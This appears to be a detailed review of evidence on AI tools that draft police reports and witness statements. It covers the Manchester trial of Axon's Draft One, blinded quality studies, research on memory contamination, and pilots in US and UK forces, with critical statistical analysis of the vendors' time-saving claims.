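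An Axon spokesperson defended the claims to Proof News, saying that they reflect many agencies' experience and that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, almost exactly the average that users claimed. Axon's 2025 post explains that users answer survey questions, including whether they saved time. The 2.2 million minutes are therefore very likely survey answers multiplied by the number of reports, and provide no evidence beyond the survey.

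If the 21.93 minutes reported saved in the survey is 41.81% of the usual time, a usual report took about 52 minutes, which is close enough to Manchester's past average of 55 to compare the two. The Manchester trial would probably have detected a saving of that size, since its logarithmic analysis puts the largest plausible saving at about 20%. The 82% figure is much further above that limit.

The Fort Collins comparison may be misleading even if the department made it in good faith. Officers may have used Draft One for simpler incidents, which take less time to write up. This is more likely because the software's default settings block its use for arrests and felonies. The department may also have timed only the narrative. Randomly assigning the use of Draft One would address the first problem, and measuring time with the records system's time stamps would address the second.

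### What the officers thought

After the trial, the team surveyed the same patrol officers and their supervisors. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that 48% of the officers assigned to use Draft One believed it had saved them time, although the trial had found no significant saving. That 48% is about 20 people at most.

Adams told the podcast that these officers were mistaken and suggested confirmation bias, because overworked people badly want such a tool to help. The trial can't quite show that they were mistaken, because an average effect near zero is compatible with some officers saving ten minutes and others losing ten, and nobody measured the effect on each officer separately. Barter's explanation is that drafting with AI takes less thinking, which "feels like time savings".

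A stronger reason to doubt the survey as evidence about the tool is that officers who had not been assigned to use it rated its usefulness, speed and effect on quality about as highly as those who had. If using the tool barely changes officers' opinions of it, those opinions probably come from somewhere else, such as the vendor's presentation or conversations with other officers.

The National Policing Institute says that "two studies involving random assignment" failed to find the savings early adopters report, and it cites the survey paper. If the second study is the survey, both rest on the same experiment, and counting them as two overstates the breadth of the evidence.

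Supervisors were more impressed and described noticeable improvements in report quality, completeness and efficiency. But they worked in the same division as the officers and probably knew who had the tool, so their answers may reflect what they expected of it.

### Supervisors who didn't know which reports used AI

In 2026 Adams and a research team gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 outside reviewers without telling them which ones officers had written with Draft One. The reviewers were all sergeants or above and had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU published. The reviewers produced 354 ratings, an average of about 4.4 per report.

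Reviewers could not tell the AI reports from the ordinary ones. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reviewer finds a randomly chosen AI report more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.50, no better than guessing. A police chief who bans drafting tools therefore can't rely on sergeants to notice when someone uses one.

Reviewers would have approved about 22% of the reports in each group, which is low but matches earlier field estimates of how often a report passes at the first attempt. Adams and colleagues had hoped in 2024 that better-written drafts might save time because sergeants would return fewer of them. The equal approval rates don't support that idea, but they don't disprove it either. If the reviewers' work was evenly spread, only about 90 of the ratings concerned AI reports, so the comparison could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

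The overall quality scores did not differ. The AI reports were more complex on software readability measures, with longer words and a higher school grade level, but the reviewers' scores did not follow those measures. The reviewers rated the AI reports significantly lower on one dimension, accuracy (p = 0.038), a difference Adams describes as moving a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

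### How strong is the accuracy result?

A p-value of 0.038 means that, if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the reviewers rated six dimensions, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one p-value this low by chance would be 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21%.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It raises the p-value for accuracy from 0.038 to 0.23, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant findings. The accuracy result fails that too if no other dimension reached significance, which seems to be the case. Bonferroni overcorrects when ratings are correlated, so a fair p-value lies somewhere between 0.038 and 0.23. No correction would be needed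 if the team had named accuracy in advance as its main outcome, but the abstract does not mention that it did.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. A fall to the 36th percentile is about 0.36 of a standard deviation. The 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly the 49th percentile, a negligible drop, to the 24th, a serious one. The AI group has only 20 reports, so two or three bad ones could account for much of the gap.

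Adams's team also points out that all six dimensions came out worse for AI, though most of the differences could be chance. If each dimension were a fair coin toss, the probability of all six being worse would be 1/64. The two-sided sign test doubles this to 2/64, or 0.031, because all six being better would have been equally unlikely.

The sign test assumes that the six scores are independent, but the same person read the same report and filled in all six. A reviewer irritated by a vague opening paragraph may have marked the report down for clarity, completeness and usefulness together. If there were no real effect and any two of the six estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all six would fall on the same side of zero would be 2/7, or about 0.29. (Each estimate behaves like its own random draw minus one shared draw, and all six have the same sign only when the shared draw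 is the highest or lowest of the seven.) With perfect correlation, six negatives would be no more informative than one. Accuracy is also one of the six scores, so the sign test partly counts the same evidence again.

The result is too weak to establish that Draft One makes reports less accurate, but it is a reason to examine accuracy more closely, and it does not support claims that AI improves accuracy.

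A more basic limitation is that the reviewers rated how accurate a report seemed, which Adams himself calls "perceived accuracy". An experienced sergeant can spot contradictions, odd sequences and unsupported claims, but she can't tell from the page whether Pruitt's driver said "two beers" or "a few beers". An invented sentence about the driver losing his balance would probably raise the rating, because she would expect to see that detail. Measuring accuracy properly requires comparing each sentence with the recording, and with the officer's account of whatever the camera missed.

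Reviewers also rated AI reports lower on completeness, which is consistent with the tool working from audio. The abstract's claim that supervisors "approve them anyway" is strong for an approval rate of 22%. It would be more careful to say that the missing information didn't make them reject AI reports more often than ordinary ones.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University planted hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order in prewritten reports, then asked experienced officers to correct the reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text and had not attended the incidents. Officers reviewing reports of their own arrests should do better, though nobody has shown by how much.

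The same researchers generated reports with three kinds of AI and found that error rates varied with the product and the type of report. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim did not go to a medical facility, without giving a reason, but the output stated that the victim had refused to go. A supervisor would have no reason to question that statement, which a defence lawyer could use to help the defendant.

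### Axon's own study of quality

Axon reached a more favorable conclusion in the study it published around the launch of Draft One. It selected 60 narratives written with AI and 60 written without it, then dropped one from each group because one had lost two of its three paragraphs before reviewers saw it and the other mentioned Draft One by name. Axon recruited 24 outside reviewers with backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion, and did not tell them which narratives had used AI. Two reviewers scored each of the remaining 118 narratives from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

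Draft One narratives scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97, p = 0.033) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75, p = 0.019). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about equal. The study did not rate accuracy.

Correcting for multiple tests weakens Axon's finding as well as Adams's. A Bonferroni correction for five tests raises Axon's two p-values to about 0.17 and 0.10, so neither is significant. Axon also averaged 113 scores per group, although 59 narratives with two reviewers each should give 118, and it doesn't explain the difference. Kulkarni and colleagues present the same results as a study of "113 pairs of reports", apparently mistaking the scores for reports. If Axon's analysis treated two scores of the same narrative as independent, its p-values are also somewhat too low.

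The greater weakness is that officers chose whether to use Draft One, so those who did may have been better or keener writers to begin with. Axon drew the narratives from customers who had agreed to share data for product development, kept those between 150 and 1,200 words, and matched the groups by type of incident. The study randomized only which reviewer received which narrative, which does not make the officers comparable.

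Still, the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, since neither found a significant difference in overall quality. Axon's coherence score depends on grammar, spelling and professional style, which language models handle well, and its reviewers were a mixed group of experts. Adams's reviewers were police supervisors, who judge reports as part of their job. The studies conflict most clearly on readability. Axon interprets its terminology result as a sign that Draft One's language is "more accessible to all audiences", while the text analysis of the Manchester reports found longer words and text that was harder to read.

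Axon also counted "very active" words used to describe suspects, such as "run", and found significantly fewer in the Draft One narratives (an average of 0.76 against 1.9). The company suggests that milder wording may better protect the presumption of innocence. That may be true when an officer exaggerates, but if the suspect did run, "run" is the right word. Without checking the recordings, Axon could not know which narratives used the right verb.

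Adams said on the podcast that he had never seen an officer get into trouble in cross-examination over a misspelled word, but that wrong or missing facts often cause trouble. By that standard, gains in coherence are welcome but minor.

### Newer versions of the tool

Both of Adams's studies evaluate Draft One as it was in 2024. The Manchester officers used a version built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the blinded reviewers read reports from that same trial, so the second study's 2026 date can wrongly suggest that it tested newer software. Language models have improved greatly since then, and Axon has changed other parts of the product.

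No randomised trial of a later version appears to have been published. Fradella and White, writing in December 2026, still rely on the 2024 trial for evidence on speed. In the ACLU's summary, Adams says that no independent evaluation supports the vendors' claims. The studies he lists include a British evaluation of a different tool, which found that reports took longer, and a study of AI note-taking for doctors, which found a saving of about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. The medical study suggests that modest savings are possible, and it is a reasonable comparison because the software also turns a recorded conversation into a record that a professional must check.

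A better model should make fewer mistakes, so officers would spend less time on corrections. It would not fill in the property list or add details that Pruitt saw but did not mention, unless the vendor also connected it to the property fields or the video. Products that prompt the officer for missing details might prevent some omissions. In May 2026, Adams called these products potentially useful but knew of no evaluation of them.

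A department could repeat much of the Manchester trial, because its records system probably stores the same time stamps, but half the officers would have to wait a few months for the new software. Adams advises police chiefs to decide before a pilot what they want to improve, such as writing time, overtime or the number of reports sergeants send back, and to measure that.

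## Experiments on memory after reading an AI draft

The Manchester trial measured how long officers took to write reports but did not test what they later remembered of the incidents. Suppose the AI draft of Pruitt's report includes "his speech was slurred", a stock phrase in drink-driving reports, though nothing in the transcript supports it. Pruitt, near the end of his shift, leaves it in. A year later he may picture the driver slurring his words and tell the jury, in good faith, that he heard it.

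In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley (2024) argues that the officer's memory and the video are two separate pieces of evidence. In Stanley's view, a report drafted from the video leaves only the video and a summary of it, which can change what the officer remembers. Stanley therefore wants officers to give their own account before they see any video or other evidence.

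An Oklahoma City police sergeant told reporters that his AI draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember another officer mentioning (Fortune, 2024). He meant this as praise, and the detail probably improved the report. But if he later testifies that he heard the other officer mention the colour, he may be remembering it from the draft.

### How later information enters a memory

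In the misinformation effect, people who encounter misleading information after an event often report it later as their own memory. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car accidents. Viewers asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into each other" gave higher speeds than viewers asked the same question with the word "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none. One explanation is that people remember the detail but forget where it came from.

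Witnesses can contaminate each other's memories in the same way. In one experiment cited in *Recounting a Common Experience*, 71% of witnesses who had discussed an event with a co-witness reported things they could not have seen. Legal psychologists have long advised police to keep witnesses from talking to each other. An AI draft made from audio may affect an officer much like a statement from a co-witness who heard the whole incident but saw none of it.

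### An experiment with AI-generated police reports

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, the participants read an AI-generated police report of the incident, which was accurate for some and contained false information for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false information significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced their perceptions, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

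The team also tried two safeguards, active error monitoring (participants reviewed the report for mistakes) and watching body-camera footage. The team called the safeguards "largely effective" in the paper's abstract but described "partial protection" in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, its summary for a conference in May. Both can be true if the safeguards removed most but not all of the effect. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives an effect size, and with 432 people even a fairly modest difference can be statistically significant.

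Both groups read AI-generated reports, so the experiment measured the harm to memory from false details, not from AI authorship. A colleague's mistaken report might have done as much harm. An AI draft differs from a colleague's report mainly in that it is written in the first person under the officer's own name, and that the officer may read one on every shift.

PsyPost describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading AI summary had slightly more false memories than a control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. A misleading chatbot had the strongest effect, which matters for products that question the officer aloud.

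Labelling text as AI-generated seems to help much less than Spearing's safeguards, which gave readers something to do. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in all, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning. According to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, it did so whether or not the researchers told them that AI had written it, and a disclaimer like those on AI platforms had no effect. The experiments tested reasoning about an article rather than memory for an incident, but research on the misinformation effect supports the same conclusion. Loftus and colleagues report that warnings about particular details work much better than general ones, and that warnings given in advance wear off after long delays. A reminder at training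 that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect Pruitt's testimony a year later.

Each safeguard also has a practical weakness. Error monitoring helps only if the officer finds the errors, and the experienced officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise missed many. Watching the footage takes time, and Axon's default setting for new user roles prevents officers from watching it in the drafting screen. According to Discover, false reports can also change what people remember seeing in body-camera footage.

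### From volunteers to officers

Spearing's participants read about the incident, whereas Pruitt stood at the window and smelled the beer. His richer memory should help him notice a false sentence, but he could still be misled. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) studied 861 US military personnel in a mock prisoner-of-war camp, part of the Navy's survival training. Each trainee faced a hostile interrogator alone for about 30 minutes and had to keep eye contact throughout.

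Some of the trainees later received a questionnaire with an instruction to describe the telephone in the interrogation room. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that 365 of these 372 trainees said there was a telephone, compared with 16 of 158 in the control group. The first figure probably exaggerates the change in memory, because the instruction implied that there was a telephone and some trainees may have gone along with it.

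The photograph test is more convincing. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed some trainees a picture of a different man while asking what "your interrogator" had done. They later answered a neutral questionnaire and looked for their interrogator in a set of nine photographs, none of which showed him. Across the study, misleading material raised the rate of false identifications from 53% to as much as 91%, according to the magazine. The trainees had been through the interrogation themselves and were trained for it, but they were hungry, short of sleep and under far more stress than an officer at a traffic stop.

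The timing in Spearing's experiment differs from police work in two ways. Pruitt can request a draft five minutes after he stops recording, while the incident is fresh. Loftus and colleagues explain that people accept misinformation more readily after a long gap, probably because they are less able to spot the discrepancy, so the experiment's 24-hour gap may overstate how easily a draft would mislead him that night. But the experiment may understate the effect on his later testimony. Repeating misinformation strengthens its effect, and Pruitt will reread the report before testifying, perhaps a year later, whereas Spearing's participants took their memory tests soon after reading it.

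Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, tested a delay closer to that of a criminal case. They interviewed Dutch soldiers about two months after a deployment to Afghanistan and briefly described a missile attack on their base on New Year's Eve, which had never happened. Of the 213 soldiers who said they had not experienced it, 55 (26%) reported seven months later that they had. The study had no control group, and the soldiers' reports of other stressful events rose by 10% on average over the same period, so part of the 26% may reflect ordinary changes in what people report over time. Some soldiers may also have misread the single questionnaire item used to measure the effect. Even so, a false detail can apparently last for months after one short conversation.

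The errors in Spearing's reports were also deliberate. The risk in practice depends on how often a draft contains a false detail, how often the officer leaves it in, and how often it then changes his memory. Planting the errors isolates the effect on memory but doesn't measure how often real drafts contain errors.

The stronger effect among people who identify with the police is harder to interpret for officers. Most officers presumably identify with the police more than the average volunteer does, so they may be more vulnerable. But if those participants were influenced because they trusted a report written by police, officers might not trust software in the same way.

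### Forgetting which words were the officer's own

Even a wholly accurate draft can leave an officer unsure what he contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each idea, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they showed the participants the sentences and asked where the ideas and the wording had come from.

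| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so in the last row people mostly credited themselves with the chatbot's ideas. They also overestimated their own accuracy. The task was very different from police work, since the participants had no incident to remember and no reason to expect cross-examination. But officers who edit AI drafts also mix their own material with the model's, and a lawyer may ask which parts came from the officer and which from the model.

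People may also remember text less well overall when AI writes it. Zindulka's participants recognised 98% of the solutions they had produced alone and 88% of those for which the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, raised a similar concern on RTI International's podcast. He calls writing "the act of thinking" and expects officers to remember less as their work shifts from writing to reviewing. Christian Quinn, the former deputy chief, fears an officer on the witness stand saying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

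### When a recording is better than memory

Unaided memory is too unreliable to protect above everything else. The 53% of false identifications in the survival-school study came before any misleading material was introduced. Officers who write witness statements by hand also add information. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* found 13 statements with details that the witness had never mentioned. Accurate information after an event can improve recall, as Loftus and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct AI draft could make an officer's testimony more accurate.

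In *Law and (rec)order*, Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020) measured what watching a recording adds to a person's account and what it displaces. (Delene Adams is not the criminologist from the Manchester trial.) At the University of Sydney, 97 students wore chest cameras while they watched a theft in virtual reality. A week later, half wrote a statement from memory. Half of all the students then watched their own footage while the rest watched a nature documentary. Finally, everyone wrote a statement or revised their earlier one.

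The students who watched their footage gave 42 to 47 correct details on average, with about one error. Those who did not gave 29, with about three errors. This large benefit is the best argument against making officers rely on memory alone.

However, the footage also led students to drop true details that their cameras had missed. On average, their heads pointed 38 degrees away from their chests, so they saw things the camera did not. These details made up 4% of the correct details in the final statements of students who watched their footage, compared with 8% for the other students, partly because the footage added so many other details. Among students who had written a first statement, those who then watched the footage deleted an average of 2.3 correct details from that statement, while those who watched the documentary deleted almost none.

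The camera does not capture the smell of beer that Pruitt noticed, and a draft made from audio also omits anything he saw but did not mention. If people leave out details that are missing from a text, as they do with details missing from footage, he might omit things he really noticed. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI drafts.

Besides an accurate account, a court needs to know what Pruitt knew when he made the arrest, because probable cause depends on it. Suppose a bystander behind him muttered that the driver had been drinking since noon, and the microphone picked it up but Pruitt didn't hear it. Including the remark in the draft would be correct, but if Pruitt came to remember hearing it, he would give a false reason for the arrest when he testified. Stanley warns that an officer could later use such audio to justify an illegal search or arrest.

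### Whether officers should give their own account first

Stanley suggests that officers dictate what happened, let software transcribe and lightly tidy their words, and keep the audio with the report. Ian Adams favours what he calls a "middle-to-middle" use of AI, in which the officer starts with an outline, rough notes or dictation, the model turns this into prose, and the officer edits every sentence. Both proposals make the officer recall the incident before reading any other version. They differ mainly in how much the model rewrites and whether the original account is kept. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends only that departments decide whether officers may see AI text before writing down their own observations.

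The most relevant evidence from real officers supports writing one's own account first. In *Writing Alone or Together* (Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen, 2018), 86 police officers went through a live training scenario in pairs. Pairs who recorded their own memories before writing a joint report included less incorrect information than pairs who wrote together immediately. However, the officers were working with a partner who had been through the same scenario, rather than with a draft written by software.

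In the Sydney experiment, however, writing a first statement did not stop students from removing off-camera details once they had watched the footage. The first statements still contained those details, so a department benefits only if it keeps the officer's first account as well as the final report. Zindulka and colleagues found that people misjudged the source of about a third of the ideas in the condition matching the middle-to-middle arrangement, where the officer supplies the facts and the model writes the sentences. Keeping a recording of the first account would also show which ideas came from the officer.

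Keeping two accounts exposes the differences between them. Some officers want to watch their footage before writing because they fear inconsistencies, according to *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025). The fear is reasonable, because the Sydney students who watched their footage each made about 16 changes to their first statements. Most of these changes added correct details, but a defence lawyer could ask about every one. Most of the largest US departments let officers watch first, but policymakers and researchers are still divided over the practice after use-of-force incidents, according to *Police recruits’ perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* (Deck, Porter and colleagues, 2025). Dictation also takes time, and the Manchester trial found no large saving to offset it.

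Software that interviews the officer might draw out more detail than a blank page does. *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training* (Roscoe, Gough and colleagues, 2024) compared written statements with structured interviews among 42 Australian officers straight after a simulated incident. Overall memory scores did not differ significantly, but the interviews produced more peripheral detail, such as objects in the room. The interviewers were people, and they avoided leading questions. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI chatbots caused more false memories in witnesses than conventional interviewing did. Milne and May, who study police interviewing, say their ongoing research finds that people's recall is worse after they talk to AI systems that validate and elaborate on their accounts. An interviewing tool should therefore let the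 officer tell the whole story before it asks anything, and then ask open questions ("How did he walk?") rather than leading ones ("Was he unsteady?").

Axon doesn't store what officers enter in Draft One's box for extra details, so the box wouldn't preserve a first account. Pruitt could instead spend two minutes describing what he saw and smelled, out of the driver's hearing and with his body camera still running. The department would then have a recording of his recollection from before any draft existed, and the transcript given to the model would include those details.

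## Pilots and evaluations in working police forces

Apart from the Manchester trial, the most detailed public evaluation of a drafting tool in police work comes from Hertfordshire, a county just north of London. Its police tried the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA) on domestic abuse cases that were not urgent enough to need a visit. An officer interviews the victim by video call. When the interview ends, ADA transcribes the audio and drafts a witness statement in two or three minutes, along with a risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer corrects the statement before the victim reads and signs it.

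Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied version 1 for the Open University while the pilot was paused. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, as well as senior officers, support staff and a representative of the developer, Anathem. They also compared 14 AI statements with 8 written by officers, and analysed call data from the force's control room. The statements came from test interviews and a few closed cases. The AI statements seem to have been unedited drafts, so the comparison shows how much correction they needed but not how good the signed versions would have been.

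### The witness's own words

ADA's drafts had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers' statements (3.9 on average against 8.8), but they were harder to read. They averaged 53 on the Flesch scale, which combines sentence length with syllables per word, while the officers' statements averaged 63. Scores of 60 to 70 count as plain English. ADA used shorter sentences but longer words than the officers did. Software that sorts texts by style labelled its drafts "academic prose" six times as often as the officers' statements. ADA's drafts also scored higher for density of information (p = 0.0005), a difference that remains clearly significant after correction for the six dimensions of style tested. The samples were small, but the results match what officers said in the interviews.

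An academic style is a bigger problem in a witness statement than in a police report. In England and Wales, the statement is supposed to match what the witness would say in court, including any swearing. An early version of ADA replaced swear words with asterisks. One officer found the word "insidious" in a draft and knew that the victim had not used it. If a victim signs such a statement and then speaks quite differently in the witness box, the defence can easily question whether the account is hers.

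The wording of a statement can also change the facts it reports. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print extracts from two statements based on the same interview. In the officer's version, the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called 999, while in ADA's he took it and disconnected the call. The officer wrote that the man put his hands around her neck and didn't squeeze, but ADA wrote twice that he had attempted to strangle her. Strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales, so the difference could affect the charge. The evaluators do not mention checking either version against the recording, and the officer's may be the inaccurate one. They estimated that about half of ADA's text would need reworking to reflect the victim's account.

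They also checked what officers told them against the project's error log, which contained several hallucinations. ADA had invented physical descriptions, the time of a threat and a man's "known history of violence". One draft stated that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the victim's view of two people outside a house, though the interview contained none of this. English police learn to ask about visibility and obstructions when a witness identifies someone, so the model probably added details that such statements usually contain. An officer could easily overlook those sentences, and they would make the identification look stronger than it was.

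Hallucinations became rarer as the developers improved the software, although some early fixes caused new faults. Omissions remained common, according to the interviews. ADA also included irrelevant details. It introduced everyone the victim had mentioned, including a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence, and it presented events out of order.

### An extra 18.5 minutes per incident

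In the control-room data, calls that led to an investigation took 54 minutes longer with ADA, 6 of them in the interview and 48 in the paperwork afterwards. Calls that did not involve a crime took 14 minutes longer, 2 in the interview and 12 in the paperwork. Most of the officers who had used ADA nevertheless said that it made preparing statements faster.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird combine these figures into 18.5 extra minutes per incident. They do not show the calculation, but about 11% of the video calls required a statement, and using that share as the weight gives almost the same answer:

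0.11 × 54 + 0.89 × 14 = 18.4 minutes

Officers completed an average of 2.37 to 3.71 incidents per shift, depending on the month. ADA would add 18.5 minutes to each one, or 44 to 69 minutes per shift. The evaluation gives 43 to 67 minutes, probably because of rounding. In practice, officers would probably complete fewer incidents. According to the news site DESIblitz, the tool was advertised as saving an hour a day.

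If the weighting above is right, about two thirds of the extra time came from non-crime calls, few of which can have needed a witness statement. Using ADA only for investigations would then cut the extra work to 14 to 22 minutes per shift, but officers would lose its summaries and risk assessments on the other calls.

These figures are imprecise because officers used ADA on too few calls for a firm estimate, call lengths vary enormously, and the force had no fully documented comparison of calls with and without the tool. The users were also helping to develop the product. The evaluators suggest that the longer interviews may be a good sign if officers were taking more care to get all the relevant information. But the 18.5 minutes exclude later work, such as a second check before the file goes to prosecutors.

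Anathem had a completely revised version 2 ready for testing by March 2025. Users had asked for a page where officers confirm the people, places and times before the model writes anything. Such a page could prevent some of the errors described above. In *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, the Open University expected version 2 to do better, but nobody appears to have published results from it.

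### American departments that judged their own pilots

Several US departments have tried Draft One, and the time savings they reported range from almost none to two thirds of the time spent writing.

| Department | Reported saving | How it measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage, Alaska | Not significant | Department's own assessment of a 90-day trial, without published figures |
| Grover Beach, California | 5 to 10 minutes per report | One officer's estimate |
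| Fresno, California | 20% | Department's estimate |
| Campbell, California | About 50 hours in the first month; 50% or 60% of writing time | Officers' estimates for the hours; no method given for the percentages |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | 23 minutes reduced to 8 | "Internal testing", with no method given |
| Leon County Sheriff's Office | 24.6 minutes reduced to 9.46 | 90-day trial, with no method given |
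| Boulder, Colorado | 30 minutes per report | Average for 26 users, with no method given |

Anchorage's trial was free and ended in late November 2024. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told a committee of the city's Assembly that the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time they saved on writing (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Matthew Barter gave the same explanation for the Manchester result. The city was still willing to buy from the vendor, Axon, and the Assembly approved a contract with the company worth roughly $12 million the following September. Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police plan $12M tech rollout* (2025) lists drones, Tasers, licence-plate readers and a camera hub among the purchases, but no drafting tool.

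Grover Beach, a department of 24 officers, also declined to buy after a free trial. Officer Raul Chavez told the local paper New Times that he saved perhaps five to ten minutes on a report that takes two or three hours, and that he did not think this justified $65 per officer per month. If an hour of an officer's time costs the city $60, the time saved would cover the licence fee once he had written 7 to 13 such reports in a month, but the city would benefit only if he used those minutes for other work.

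Fort Collins was one of Axon's two initial pilot sites and met the company weekly to suggest changes, according to Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports*. Those meetings led to Draft One's option for short reports. The department reported a time saving of 64% to 67%, which matches the fall from 23 minutes to 8, so both figures probably come from the same testing. An officer there told CNN that a 45-minute report now took him 10 minutes, as Duffy and Williams reported. According to 9News, 70 officers had produced nearly 300 reports with the tool at one point in the pilot, or about four each.

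Fort Collins let officers use Draft One for every type of case, so the department's short writing times weren't the result of Axon's default block on arrests and felonies. But officers could still choose which reports to draft with it. The department had switched off the check that inserts absurd sentences for officers to find, which may have made reports quicker to finish but removed one of the few signs that officers were reading the drafts.

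KQED reported that Campbell's figure of 50 hours came from what officers told the department. It can't be converted to a percentage without the number of reports. Axon gives Campbell's saving as 50% in its 2025 post on time savings and 60% in its case study of the department. In the 2025 post, Axon describes Campbell, Fort Collins, Leon County and Boulder as examples of agencies "conducting independent studies". The departments may be independent of Axon, but they were assessing a product they had chosen to try, and Axon does not explain in the post how any of them measured time.

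The figures can't all refer to the same task. Boulder's officers supposedly saved 30 minutes per report, more than an entire report took in Leon County or Fort Collins before AI. If Leon County and Fort Collins timed only the narrative, their percentages would not apply to all of an officer's paperwork.

Fresno's chief, Mindy Casto, was more candid, acknowledging in Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?* that her department has no scientific way to calculate the time saved and that the 20% is an estimate. That figure is the only percentage in the table that the main Manchester results do not clearly contradict, because it is at the edge of what that trial could rule out.

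### British trials of arrest statements, case files and advice

Kent and Essex, two neighbouring English forces, have tested Draft One more cautiously than most American departments. By June 2026 they had 82 testers and 560 AI reports, none of which had been used in a live case, according to minutes of Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2026). The testers used it for simple arrest statements by officers and for reviewing digital material, but not for statements by victims or witnesses.

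A major crime team reported a 90% time saving, measured against watching the footage rather than writing a report. Summarising a recording may well suit a language model better than describing an arrest the officer made, because nobody expects the summary to contain the officer's own observations. A team that manages known offenders reported saving 50% on its summaries.

The forces also had Draft One generate reports for 20 old cases. Reviewers found no hallucinations, but the drafts left out exhibit references and details about victims and witnesses that nobody had said aloud. The lack of hallucinations is encouraging, but if 14% of such reports contained them, a sample of 20 would have none about 5% of the time.

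South Yorkshire Police and partners including the software firm Fuzzy Labs built a prototype to help officers assemble case files for prosecutors. It uses free, open-source language models and runs within police systems. The tool summarises the case, builds a timeline, compares the evidence with what the law requires prosecutors to prove, and points out inconsistencies between interviews and other documents. South Yorkshire Police's *Police STAR Fund 24/25*, a project summary, estimates that the tool "could halve" preparation time with further development, but contains no timings to support this forecast. Pointing out inconsistencies is a promising use because an officer can check whether the two passages conflict, but officers would not notice inconsistencies the model missed unless they also read the documents.

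Humberside Police tested an assistant called Cecil, which answers officers' questions about procedure from the force's approved policies and legislation. Many answers arrived in under seven seconds. BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice* reports a potential saving of more than 23,000 officer hours a year, an extrapolation that assumes officers would put every procedural question to Cecil. Cecil's good accuracy scores in the trial matter more than its speed, since a colleague at the next desk can also answer in seconds, and an officer who asks whether he may search a car is likely to act on the answer immediately.

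### Volunteers, practice and the choice of cases

Small pilots without a control group are good for finding practical problems. Fortune reported that police in Fort Collins found Draft One worked badly around the noise of downtown bars. Police in Grover Beach found that drafts left out what dispatchers had told officers over the radio, such as a warning about weapons. In East Palo Alto, California, an officer who had interviewed a family partly in Spanish told KQED that the draft mixed up who was speaking and who was related to whom.

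Testing a tool on closed cases lets a force find some errors before they affect anyone. Fradella and White describe an Australian test of Draft One in which the draft included a claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who checked the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were no threats.

Pilots also show how officers adapt to a tool. One Hertfordshire officer began asking questions in the order that ADA's statement would present the answers, which reduced editing. Colleagues worried that this would make interviews robotic and that victims would disclose less. Official procedure required officers to stay in contact with the victim until she signed the statement, but some ended the call and finished the statement later.

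The Hertfordshire users thought ADA would work best on straightforward cases with a single offence, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird give shoplifting as an example. They add that a template might handle such cases just as well. If so, ADA would offer the least benefit in these cases.

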